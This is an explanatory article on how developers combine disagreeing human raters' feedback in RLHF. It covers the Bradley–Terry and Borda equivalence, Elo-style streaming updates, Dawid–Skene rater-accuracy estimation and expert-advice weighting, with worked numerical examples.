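# Combining feedback on AI behaviour from raters who disagree, as it arrives over time

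## Raters, comparisons and feedback that arrives over time

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. The most likely continuation of a question may not be a helpful or truthful answer, so developers train their models further on human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they judged better. These people often disagree, and their judgments rarely arrive all at once. To train a single model on their feedback, the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one score, ranking, decision or model update. The choice of rule determines whose judgment counts when people want different things.

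A rater is anyone whose judgment of an AI output a developer collects, such as a paid annotator, a user, a volunteer or a person who files a report. A feedback stream is a set of judgments that arrive over time and that the developer starts using before all of them have arrived.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields pairwise comparisons, which record the better of two answers, so four answers give six comparisons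 and nine give 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers in the raters' place. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

A reward model needs some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, then

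P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 0.2 has about a 55% chance. Training finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If 55 out of 100 raters prefer a to b, and there are no other comparisons, the best-fitting lead for a is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2.

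The last step treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The developer looks for a policy whose average score is high after subtracting a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy comes to favour answers that the reward model overrates.

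The strength of the penalty matters a good deal when raters disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal outcome of the trade-off, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β rises as the penalty weakens. If the starting model produces two answers equally often, and a 55 to 45 majority gives one of them a lead of 0.2 in r, that answer ends up with 55% of their combined probability when β is 1 and 88% when β is 10. A weak penalty can therefore turn a narrow majority among raters into near-uniformity in what the model writes, even though no rater has voted on how strong the penalty should be.

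Direct preference optimisation, another widely used method, adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves and skips the separate reward model.

### Who the raters are and what they give

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces generate the data for the most popular language models. Other judgments come from ordinary users and from visitors to Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two models. Developers also use AI models as raters, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems.

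A few people can supply most of the data used to train a model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic and reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data.

Comparisons are the most common form of feedback. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, but developers often discard this information. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of how strong the preference was. Raters can also score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had used thumbs data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an update the month before.

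Implicit feedback is a judgment inferred from behaviour, such as keeping or deleting a suggested edit. *DMA* (2025) describes a system that looks up documents before it answers. The system uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as whether users copy an answer or ask for a new one. Users also express judgments in conversation, which *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts into praise and four kinds of negative response: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for clarification. People can also report a harmful or faulty answer, but contented users have little reason to file a report.

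These kinds of feedback are hard to put on one scale. A comparison ranks two answers without showing whether either is good, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. A thumbs-down records dissatisfaction with one answer, but not what would have been better.

### One collection, repeated rounds, continuous updating

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, where the developer has only a dataset collected beforehand, from online RLHF, where the developer can gather more comparisons during training. InstructGPT was close to offline. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could repeat the cycle of comparison and training indefinitely, but most of their comparisons were between answers from early models trained only to imitate the contractors.

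Anthropic's 2022 project is an early example of retraining a chat assistant on fresh feedback at regular intervals. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week for about five weeks. In each round, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their best current policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and then new policies on the mixture. They did this because a reward model is least reliable on very good answers, which are rare in its training data, and better policies produce more of them.

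The weekly rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from an intermediate stage. To check that the benefit did not come merely from having more data, the team trained two models on datasets of the same size, one taken entirely from the initial model and the other taken equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is decent evidence that it matters which answers raters see, although it covers only helpfulness and one company's models.

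According to Lambert, developers who buy comparisons from a data vendor still tend to get them in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a typical contract. The cycle has become far shorter when the feedback comes from users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the coding company Cursor could ship a retrained model as often as every five hours.

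### A running example

Suppose a user asks a question and the model can give three answers, x, y and z. Group 1, which is 55% of the raters, ranks them x, y, z from best to worst. Group 2, the other 45%, ranks them y, z, x. For example, x might be short and blunt, y longer and carefully qualified, and z a padded version of y. Group 1 wants brevity, group 2 wants the qualifications, and neither wants the padding.

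| Comparison | Group 1 (55%) | Group 2 (45%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | y | x wins, 55 to 45 |
| x against z | x | z | x wins, 55 to 45 |
| y against z | y | y | y wins, 100 to 0 |

Answer x beats each of the others in a majority comparison. In voting theory that makes it the Condorcet winner.

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this table. The two 55 to 45 results would put x about 0.2 ahead of both y and z. That would give y and z equal scores, so the formula would predict an even split between them, but every rater prefers y to z. A reward model fitted to these comparisons can only fit them approximately. Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions it ranks answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would.

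### Error, or a difference in values

The 45% may be mistaken about a best answer that all the raters are trying to identify. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most RLHF methods in effect assume this, since they posit one underlying reward function and so treat disagreement as noise. Alternatively, the 45% may have made no mistake and simply want something different from the other raters.

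If raters disagree only because some of them are mistaken, majority voting has a strong justification, which the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of picking the better of two answers, a majority of 101 raters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. So the developer should collect more judgments and follow the majority, perhaps giving extra weight to raters with a good record.

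None of this applies when raters differ in values. A thousand more raters would establish more precisely that the split is 55 to 45, but the developer would still have to decide what to do about it. The model could always give x, always give y (the first choice of 45% and the second choice of everyone else), alternate between them, or give each group what it prefers. These options treat people differently, and a larger sample cannot show that one of them is correct. Weighting raters by how often they agree with the majority is unfair here, because group 2 will look inaccurate merely for being outnumbered. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged part of this problem, conceding that following the average labeler may be undesirable, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

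The rate of agreement among raters doesn't show whether they disagree because they hold different values or because some of them make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. In the running example, two raters picked at random agree 67% of the time on average over the three comparisons, though nobody has made an error. Raters who shared the same values but each chose wrongly about one time in five would agree at the same rate.

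Records are more informative when they link each comparison to its rater. If the votes against x were independent slips, about half of the raters would place x above one of the other two answers and below the other. In the example nobody does this, and Group 2 always places x below both. That consistency is evidence against random error, but a shared misconception would produce the same pattern.

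Raters sometimes make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. Adding raters does not fix this, because when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority vote of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong.

There is also direct evidence that some disagreement is not due to carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled posts for hateful or offensive content and highlighted the words that justified the label. Among pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, most had highlighted substantially the same words, and some exactly the same ones. They had evidently read the post but drew the line between the two labels in different places. This may reflect their values,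 but it could also reflect a vague definition of "hateful". Values are a clearer explanation in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where specialists rating AI answers on mental health disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging two such philosophies may produce a treatment that neither side would endorse.

Not every disagreement fits one of the two readings. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity and differences of interpretation among the causes, and two raters who understand a prompt differently may share both their standards and their values. A single stream of feedback will contain all of these kinds of disagreement, and someone has to sort them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes one attempt, which extracted complaints from real conversations and found that some were matters of taste.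 One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and afterwards wanted it vegan. An AI model then decided whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which is itself a judgment about values. A complaint about a wrong cooking time should change the recipe for everyone, while the request for a vegan version should change it only for the user who asked.

### What timing adds

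So far the 55% and the 45% have stood still. In a feedback stream they need not.

The pool of raters can change over time. Bai and colleagues warned that their pool of crowdworkers was not fixed and that its quality probably improved during the project, which complicates any comparison between early and late models. In the running example, a modest shift is enough to reverse the outcome. If the first 100 raters split 55 to 45 for x over y, and another 100 in the second batch split 40 to 60, only 47.5% of all the raters favour x over y, and x now loses to both of its rivals. A developer who stopped after the first batch would conclude that x beats y, while one who counts only the second would conclude that x clearly loses.

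The same numbers could come from the same 200 people at two different times, if some of them had changed their minds. That would call for a different response, because a person's new judgment replaces their old one, whereas the judgment of a rater who has left may still represent some users. Raters' judgments may also shift within a single working session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes a stable preference behind each label, and hypothesises that the rater's state shifts during labelling. Datasets often include timestamps, which could be used to test this.

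Finally, the model being judged changes, partly because of the earlier feedback. The last reward model of Bai and colleagues predicted raters' choices correctly 74% of the time on answers from the initial model, but only 67% of the time on answers from the retrained ones. They took this to mean that better answers are harder to tell apart. If so, raters' choices can become less predictable even if the raters don't change. Retraining also affects which answers raters compare. If the first round pushes the model towards x, the model may seldom produce z again. Later raters will then rarely compare y with z, so the new feedback will rarely include the one judgment that everybody shared.

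## Pooling all feedback acts as a voting rule

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to pool all the raters' comparisons, ignoring who made each one, and fit a single reward model to them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe this as still the standard approach for the leading models. If raters want different things, the fitted model can only be a compromise between them, and fitting it this way amounts to using a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

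### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

An answer's Borda score is its average share of wins against the other answers. In the running example, x wins 55% of its comparisons with y and 55% of those with z, so its score is 0.55. Answer y wins 45% against x and 100% against z, so its score is 0.725. Answer z wins 45% against x and none against y, so its score is 0.225. Jean-Charles de Borda's rule picks the answer with the highest score, which here is y.

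Halpern and colleagues set out the theorem that connects this rule to reward models. Under idealised conditions, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for a single prompt put answer a above answer b exactly when a has the higher Borda score. The developer must know the true share of raters on each side of every pair, as if from an infinite number of comparisons, and must draw both answers in a comparison independently from the same distribution. Each answer's score must be able to change without affecting any other, and the best-fitting scores must be finite.

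The proof is short. Training looks for the scores with the lowest loss. If we nudge the score of answer a, the loss changes in proportion to the average, over a's opponents b, of

(predicted share preferring a to b) − (actual share preferring a to b)

At the best fit this average is zero for every answer, since otherwise a nudge would improve the fit. So each answer's average predicted share of wins equals its average actual share, which is its Borda score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer's predicted share against any given opponent rises with its own score. All answers face the same mix of opponents, so the one with the higher average must have the higher score. (The mix includes the answer itself, and a draw against itself counts as half a win. When the three answers are equally common, this leaves their order unchanged.)

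Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation leads to the same ranking. The method raises the probability of the answers with the highest Borda scores by the largest factor.

In the running example, the best fit puts y about 0.53 above x, and x about 0.99 above z.

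| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| y over x | 45% | 63% |
| x over z | 55% | 73% |
| y over z | 100% | 82% |

The fit predicts the wrong win rate for every pair and the wrong winner between x and y, but it gets each answer's average win rate right. For example, it predicts that x wins 37% of the time against y and 73% against z, which gives the correct average of 55%.

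Pooling therefore picks y, although 55% of raters prefer x. The result depends on z, an answer that nobody ranks first. Group 2 ranks x below both y and z, so x loses two comparisons in that group, while y loses only one in group 1. With these rankings, and with the three answers equally common, x comes first only if group 1 makes up more than two-thirds of the raters. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of this example with five people and three colours. Three of the five prefer blue, but red wins 7 comparisons to blue's 6.

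### Taking the majority label first

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce the judgments on each pair to the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Answer x wins two contests, y wins one and z wins none, so x comes first.

Copeland's rule respects the majority but ignores its size. A 55 to 45 win for x counts the same as y's unanimous win over z. It also often produces ties, as *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out. If a third of raters ranked the answers x, y, z, another third y, z, x and the rest z, x, y, each answer would win one contest, so the rule would give no winner.

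*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities and picks a Condorcet winner if a single rater labels each comparison. But the majority in the data is then just the choice of whoever labelled that pair. Suppose the developer gives each of the three pairs in the example to a different rater, chosen at random. Then y wins both of its contests 45% of the time, x wins both of its contests only 30% of the time, and the other 25% of cases are three-way ties. A reward model trained on thousands of similar prompts will probably average over these chance results, which brings it back towards the Borda count.

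### Updating the scores after every vote

A developer who receives votes one at a time can update the scores after each of them. The usual method is an Elo-style update, after the system that Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. When a rater compares a with b,

new score of a = old score of a + k × (outcome − prediction)

The outcome is 1 if the rater chose a and 0 otherwise. The prediction is the Bradley–Terry probability that a wins, and k is the step size. The score of b moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. This update is the expression from the proof above with its sign reversed, applied to one comparison at a time. If the steps are small and the votes come in random order, the scores fluctuate around the pooled fit, so they tend to rank answers by Borda score.

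The order of the votes matters because each vote changes the prediction. If k = 0.1 and x and y start at equal scores, a first vote for x raises its score by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. If x already leads by 2, the predicted chance of a vote for x is 88%, so another vote for x raises its score by only 0.012, while a vote for y lowers x's score by 0.088. A vote that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than a vote that agrees.

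Suppose that 100 raters compare x with y, and 55 choose x. If all of x's supporters vote first, the final scores give x a 16% chance of beating y. If y's supporters vote first, that chance is 88%. Fitting the scores once to all 100 votes gives 55%. The groups could vote in such an order without planning to, for example because they live in different time zones.

When the scores are nearly even, each new vote shrinks the influence of all earlier ones by about 5%, so a vote loses half its weight after roughly 14 more. Random order helps, but the scores still fluctuate. With this step size, they would put y ahead of x roughly a quarter of the time, even if a steady 55% of votes favoured x. A smaller step makes the scores steadier but slower to reflect a real change in what raters want. A developer with a complete dataset can shuffle it and go through it several times, but one who uses votes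 as they arrive has to choose the step size k, which determines how quickly old votes stop counting.

### The result depends on which answers raters see

An answer's Borda score depends on which answers it is compared with, and in AI training those usually come from the model itself. In the running example, y comes first if z makes up more than 10% of the answers the developer samples for comparison, and x comes first if z makes up less. Every rater prefers y to z, so y leads only when enough of the comparisons are against z.

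This can reverse the result from one round of training to the next. Suppose the starting model gives the three answers equally often, and the developer trains it on the fitted scores with β = 2, where β is the strength of optimisation from the previous section. The new model gives y 72% of the time, x 25% and z 3%. If the developer then collects new comparisons from this model and fits a reward model to those alone, x comes first, even though no rater has left or changed their mind. Mixing in the old comparisons, as Anthropic did in 2022, would reduce this effect.

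Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater, in which raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two answers wins. They stress that the problem would remain even with infinite data.

Language models make this worse because they can express one answer in many ways. If the model writes ten paraphrases of z, y is compared with ten answers it easily beats. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It comes with a proof that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores, but someone still has to choose the similarity measure that defines a near-duplicate.

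### Reward models that cannot score each answer freely

So far each answer has had its own score. Real reward models instead compute scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every answer. This lets them score answers that no rater has judged, but it also means that the theorem no longer holds and that the models lose a guarantee the Borda count provides.

Borda scores always respect a unanimous preference. If every rater prefers y to z, then y beats any third answer at least as often as z does, so y has the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that this guarantee can fail when a reward model's score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. For the Bradley–Terry loss, and for each of a broad class of other convex losses, there are some answers, features and raters for which the reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

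A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose an answer's score is its length times a weight w, the lengths of x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3, and group 1 has shrunk to 20% of the raters. 80% of raters prefer each of the longer answers to x, which pushes w up. All raters prefer y to z, which pushes w down, but not far enough. The best-fitting w is about 0.27, so the padded answer z gets the highest score. The model predicts that 57% of raters prefer z to y, though none do.

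A reward model that could distinguish padding from useful qualification would get this case right, and large reward models use much more than length. But Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), extend the failure to richer kinds of reward model. These proofs show that reversals are possible, but not how common they are in practice. Near-unanimous pairs in existing datasets would be a good place to look for them.

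Shared parameters also complicate the effect of a single new vote. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove that if training has reached a well-behaved minimum, adding a vote for y over z with a very small weight does not reduce y's lead over z. This holds for direct preference optimisation and many related methods. But the model may still produce y less often, because both scores can fall. For example, if y's score drops by 0.1 and z's by 0.3, y's lead grows by 0.2, but the model may now produce another response, x, more often at y's expense.

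They also observed such changes in practice. They trained six of Meta's Llama models on a public dataset of comparisons and recorded the scores before and after individual training steps. Sometimes the chosen answer's score fell or the rejected answer's score rose. They prove that a vote for an answer never lowers its probability if each answer has its own free score, but this guarantee does not extend to real models, even if the developer counts every vote honestly.

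### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison does not record how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far this can lower average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A parameter, s, sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. At s = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first about 99% of the time. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the rule achieves.

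Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of users value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. At s = 5, a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always votes for it and the majority votes against it only 62% of the time. The other answers also tie with one another. The votes therefore don't reveal that a has a higher average utility (0.2) than every other answer (0.08).

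Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about s/2, or 2.5 at s = 5. A maximal lottery achieves this bound. It picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other distribution beats it in expected majority comparison. Pooling does not achieve the bound, since its distortion is at least about s for large s. Its distortion can grow no faster than s², and at s = 5 it is at most about 6.4. The same bounds apply to public leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes.

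Those figures assume that nothing keeps the policy close to the starting model. With such a limit, the distortion from pooling can grow exponentially with s. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but is wrong about the two answers the policy has to choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be as bad when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. That case is closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022, so the exponential result is better read as a warning about mismatched data than as an estimate of the distortion in a normal project. These are all worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less.

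### One comparison per rater, or two

A developer might care about how evenly utility is spread among raters, as well as its average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first. To make that choice, the developer has to know how much raters differ.

One comparison per rater cannot distinguish indifferent raters from committed raters who disagree. If half choose a and half choose b, they may all have picked at random, or half may strongly prefer a and half b. The records look the same in both cases. Two similar comparisons per rater make it possible to tell them apart, because indifferent raters choose the same kind of answer twice only about half the time, while committed raters nearly always do.

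Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They assume that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, that all raters have the same overall strength of preference, and that the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any desired combination of features. One comparison per rater then reveals the average of the raters' weights but not their spread, while two reveal the entire distribution, given enough raters. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also find that binary comparisons are not enough to recover differing preferences, whereas rankings of three or more answers are.

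The first half of the theorem implies that there should be no distortion, because one comparison per rater reveals the average weights, which let the developer find the answer with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues find distortion because they allow a small group to care ten times as much as everyone else, whereas Ge and colleagues give all raters the same overall strength of preference. The more realistic assumption probably depends on the subject. Assuming equal strength seems safe enough for the length of a recipe and much less so for advice about a medical condition that few raters have.

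Ge and colleagues note that datasets typically drop the rater's identity, so even a developer who collected many judgments from each person may be unable to link them. Developers could easily fix this by keeping an anonymous code for each rater. Ge and colleagues also show that a single question per rater can be enough if it asks whether the rater strongly prefers one answer. As the previous section described, developers often collect this kind of information and then discard it.

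### Broad acceptability or bland compromise

In the running example, there is a good case for a developer to want the Borda winner, y. No rater ranks y last, while 45% rank x last. If each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0, the average value is 0.725 for y and 0.55 for x, the same as their Borda scores. If a single model has to serve everyone, an answer that all raters find acceptable seems better than one that 55% love and the rest dislike.

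The argument depends on those even steps. If group 1 valued y at only 0.1, because it found long answers nearly as bad as padded ones, the comparisons would be the same, but the average for y would fall to 0.505 and x would be the better choice.

Critics reply that the Borda count favours bland answers. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of raters. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score. The example also counts against majority voting, because medium summaries beat each of the others with 50.3% of the vote. Both rules fail here because they ignore how strongly people feel.

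Shirali and colleagues find the same pattern in survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". From the responses, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with no stated leaning valued each option. The fourth option had the highest average value. But when all options appeared equally often as opponents in the comparisons, the third had the highest Borda score, although it was only each group's second or third preference. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as an opponent changed the Borda winner. They chose this question to illustrate the problem, but report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

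*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the Borda count may be one reason some language models come across as a "safe average". That is plausible, but a bland model is weak evidence for it, because explicit safety training or raters who prefer cautious answers could have the same effect. A better test would be to train one model on the pooled comparisons and another on majority labels from the same votes, then see whether raters find the first one blander.

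## Weighting raters by their past accuracy

Pooling gives every comparison equal weight, whoever made it. If raters disagree because some of them make mistakes, a developer can do better by giving more weight to the raters who are usually right. The developer can infer accuracy from how often raters agree with one another, or wait until events show who was right. Both approaches assume that each question has a right answer.

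### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They developed it for patient records, where observers can record a detail wrongly and nobody knows the true value.

The method usually starts with the majority label for each item, then alternates between two steps until the estimates stabilise. One step estimates each rater's error rates from the current label probabilities. The other uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.

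Zhu, Xu and Yan (2015), in *Online Crowdsourcing*, give the formulas. Let c(l, g) be the chance that a particular rater gives label g to an item whose right label is l. In the first step, the probability that l is the right label is proportional to the product of c(l, g) over all the raters, where g is the label each of them gave. In the second step, for each rater,

new c(l, g) = (sum of P(l) over the items the rater labelled g) / (sum of P(l) over all the items the rater labelled)

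where P(l) is the probability from the first step. The error rates can differ between labels, so the method can represent a rater who catches most factual errors but also flags many correct claims.

Suppose raters A, B and C each check the same 100 answers for factual errors. All three agree on 47 answers. A disagrees with the other two on 11, B on 21 and C on 21. For simplicity, assume that each rater's error rate is the same whichever label is right, and that both labels are equally likely before anyone rates an answer.

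If the majority is always right, A has an error rate of 11% and B and C have 21% each. On the 11 answers where A stands alone, either A is wrong and the others are right, with a relative probability of 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069, or A is right and the others are both wrong, with 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. So the majority has only a 64% chance of being right on these answers. Recalculating the error rates with that probability raises those of B and C to 25%, which lowers the majority's chance to 54% in the next round and to just under 50% in the one after. From then on the method favours A's answer. It settles on error rates of 5% for A and 30% for each of the others, and gives A a 78% chance of being right when the other two disagree with A.

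The evidence for this is that A agrees with B on 68 answers and with C on 68, while B and C agree on only 58. We would expect this pattern if A were accurate and B and C made frequent, unrelated mistakes. But the method never checks labels against the facts, so error rates of 95% for A and 70% for B and C would fit the data equally well. The method rules these rates out only by assuming that raters are usually right.

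### Running the method on a stream

Dawid and Skene's procedure, which they called "slow but sure", needs every label in every round. The version in *Online Crowdsourcing* handles one item at a time. It estimates each new item's correct label from the current error rates, then moves its running averages for each rater a small step towards what that item implies. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items so far, old and new items end up with about the same influence.

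Zhu and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions this version reaches a point where no small change to the error rates would improve the fit. A better fit may exist elsewhere, which is also true of the original method. The proof assumes that items arrive in random order from a fixed set, so it doesn't cover raters who improve with practice or get tired. A developer who expects such changes could keep the steps from shrinking, though the estimates would then be noisier.

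They tested the method on three datasets with known right answers. The figures are the percentages of items that each method labelled wrongly.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10.3% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Breed of dog in a photo | 17.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Relevance of a web page to a search | 26.9% | 16.0% | 14.2% |

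Estimating raters' accuracy clearly helped on these tasks, and processing the items one by one did not make the results worse. The last figure is somewhat optimistic, because the step size was chosen to work best on the same dataset.

In *Fast Dawid-Skene*, Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018) speed up the method for real-time use by committing to the most likely label in each round instead of carrying probabilities forward. They report that it runs up to about eight times faster with similar accuracy. But this shortcut can miss what the slower method finds. In the example with A, B and C, the majority is still more likely to be right after the first round, so a version that starts from the majority labels and commits at that point never discovers that A is the best rater.

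### Raters who copy an AI model

The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is false when they use the same chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for submitting AI-written work. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Cox relies on a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, which aren't enough to establish how common the practice is.

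The more raters copy the same source, the more reliable those raters look. Suppose B and C both submit the same chatbot's judgments, which are right 70% of the time, while A works alone and is right 95% of the time. B and C now always agree, and A differs from them on 32% of answers. Starting from the majority answers, the Dawid–Skene method estimates that B and C never make mistakes and that A is wrong 32% of the time. In fact, A is right on 89% of the answers where they differ.

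Developers therefore need evidence from outside the labels. According to Cox, reviewers of contractors' work look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion. They must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI-detection tools, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Questions with known answers would also expose B and C in the example, who would get 30% of them wrong.

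Another contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. The method handles this better. It gives no weight to votes from a rater who chooses at random between two labels, because that rater is wrong half the time. A rater who nearly always picks the worse answer is almost as informative as an honest one, because the method comes to count their votes in reverse.

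That ability to reverse votes does harm when the disagreement is about values. Suppose all the raters in the running example judge many prompts, each with a short answer like x and a qualified answer like y. Group 1 always picks the short answer and group 2 always picks the qualified one. The majority label is "short" every time, so the method gives group 1 an error rate of about zero and group 2 one of about 100%. Each vote from group 2 for a qualified answer then counts as further evidence for the short one, so a 55 to 45 split produces near-certainty in favour of the short answer.

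### Prediction with expert advice

If the right answer eventually becomes known, the developer can score raters against it. The theory of prediction with expert advice studies this situation. In each round, several people forecast an event, such as whether it will rain, and the learner combines their forecasts into one. Once the outcome is known, the learner and each forecaster incur a loss that depends on how far off they were. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, an election forecaster that weighted pollsters partly by their past performance.

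Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single forecaster, whom the learner can identify only in hindsight. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round stays constant, but if it grows like √T, the average shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of exactly √T averages 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

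A simple method achieves this. Every forecaster starts with the same weight, and after each round the learner multiplies each weight by 1 minus a small multiple of that forecaster's loss. These reductions compound, so after many rounds most of the weight belongs to the forecasters with the lowest total loss. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, give the resulting regret as of order √(T ln N) for N forecasters over T rounds. This bound grows slowly with N, so going from 10 forecasters to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.7. For squared error, a well-tuned variant lowers the regret to order ln N, however long it runs.

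### Hao and Duan's mechanism

Hao and Duan (2024) apply this idea to RLHF in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Each round might last a week and has three stages.

1. The current model writes pairs of answers to a batch of prompts. For each pair, every rater reports a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they prefer the first answer.
2. The developer takes the weighted average of the reports on each pair and trains the model on these averages by direct preference optimisation.
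3. The developer releases the model, learns from customers which answer in each pair they actually prefer, and updates the raters' weights.

All weights start at 1, and the update is

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error)

where the error is the difference between the rater's report and the outcome, which is 1 if customers prefer the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second. Suppose α is 0.1 and a rater reports 0.9 on a single pair. If customers prefer the first answer, the squared error is 0.01 and the rater loses 0.1% of their weight. If customers prefer the second, the squared error is 0.81 and the rater loses 8.1%. Everyone's weight falls over time, but only relative weights matter.

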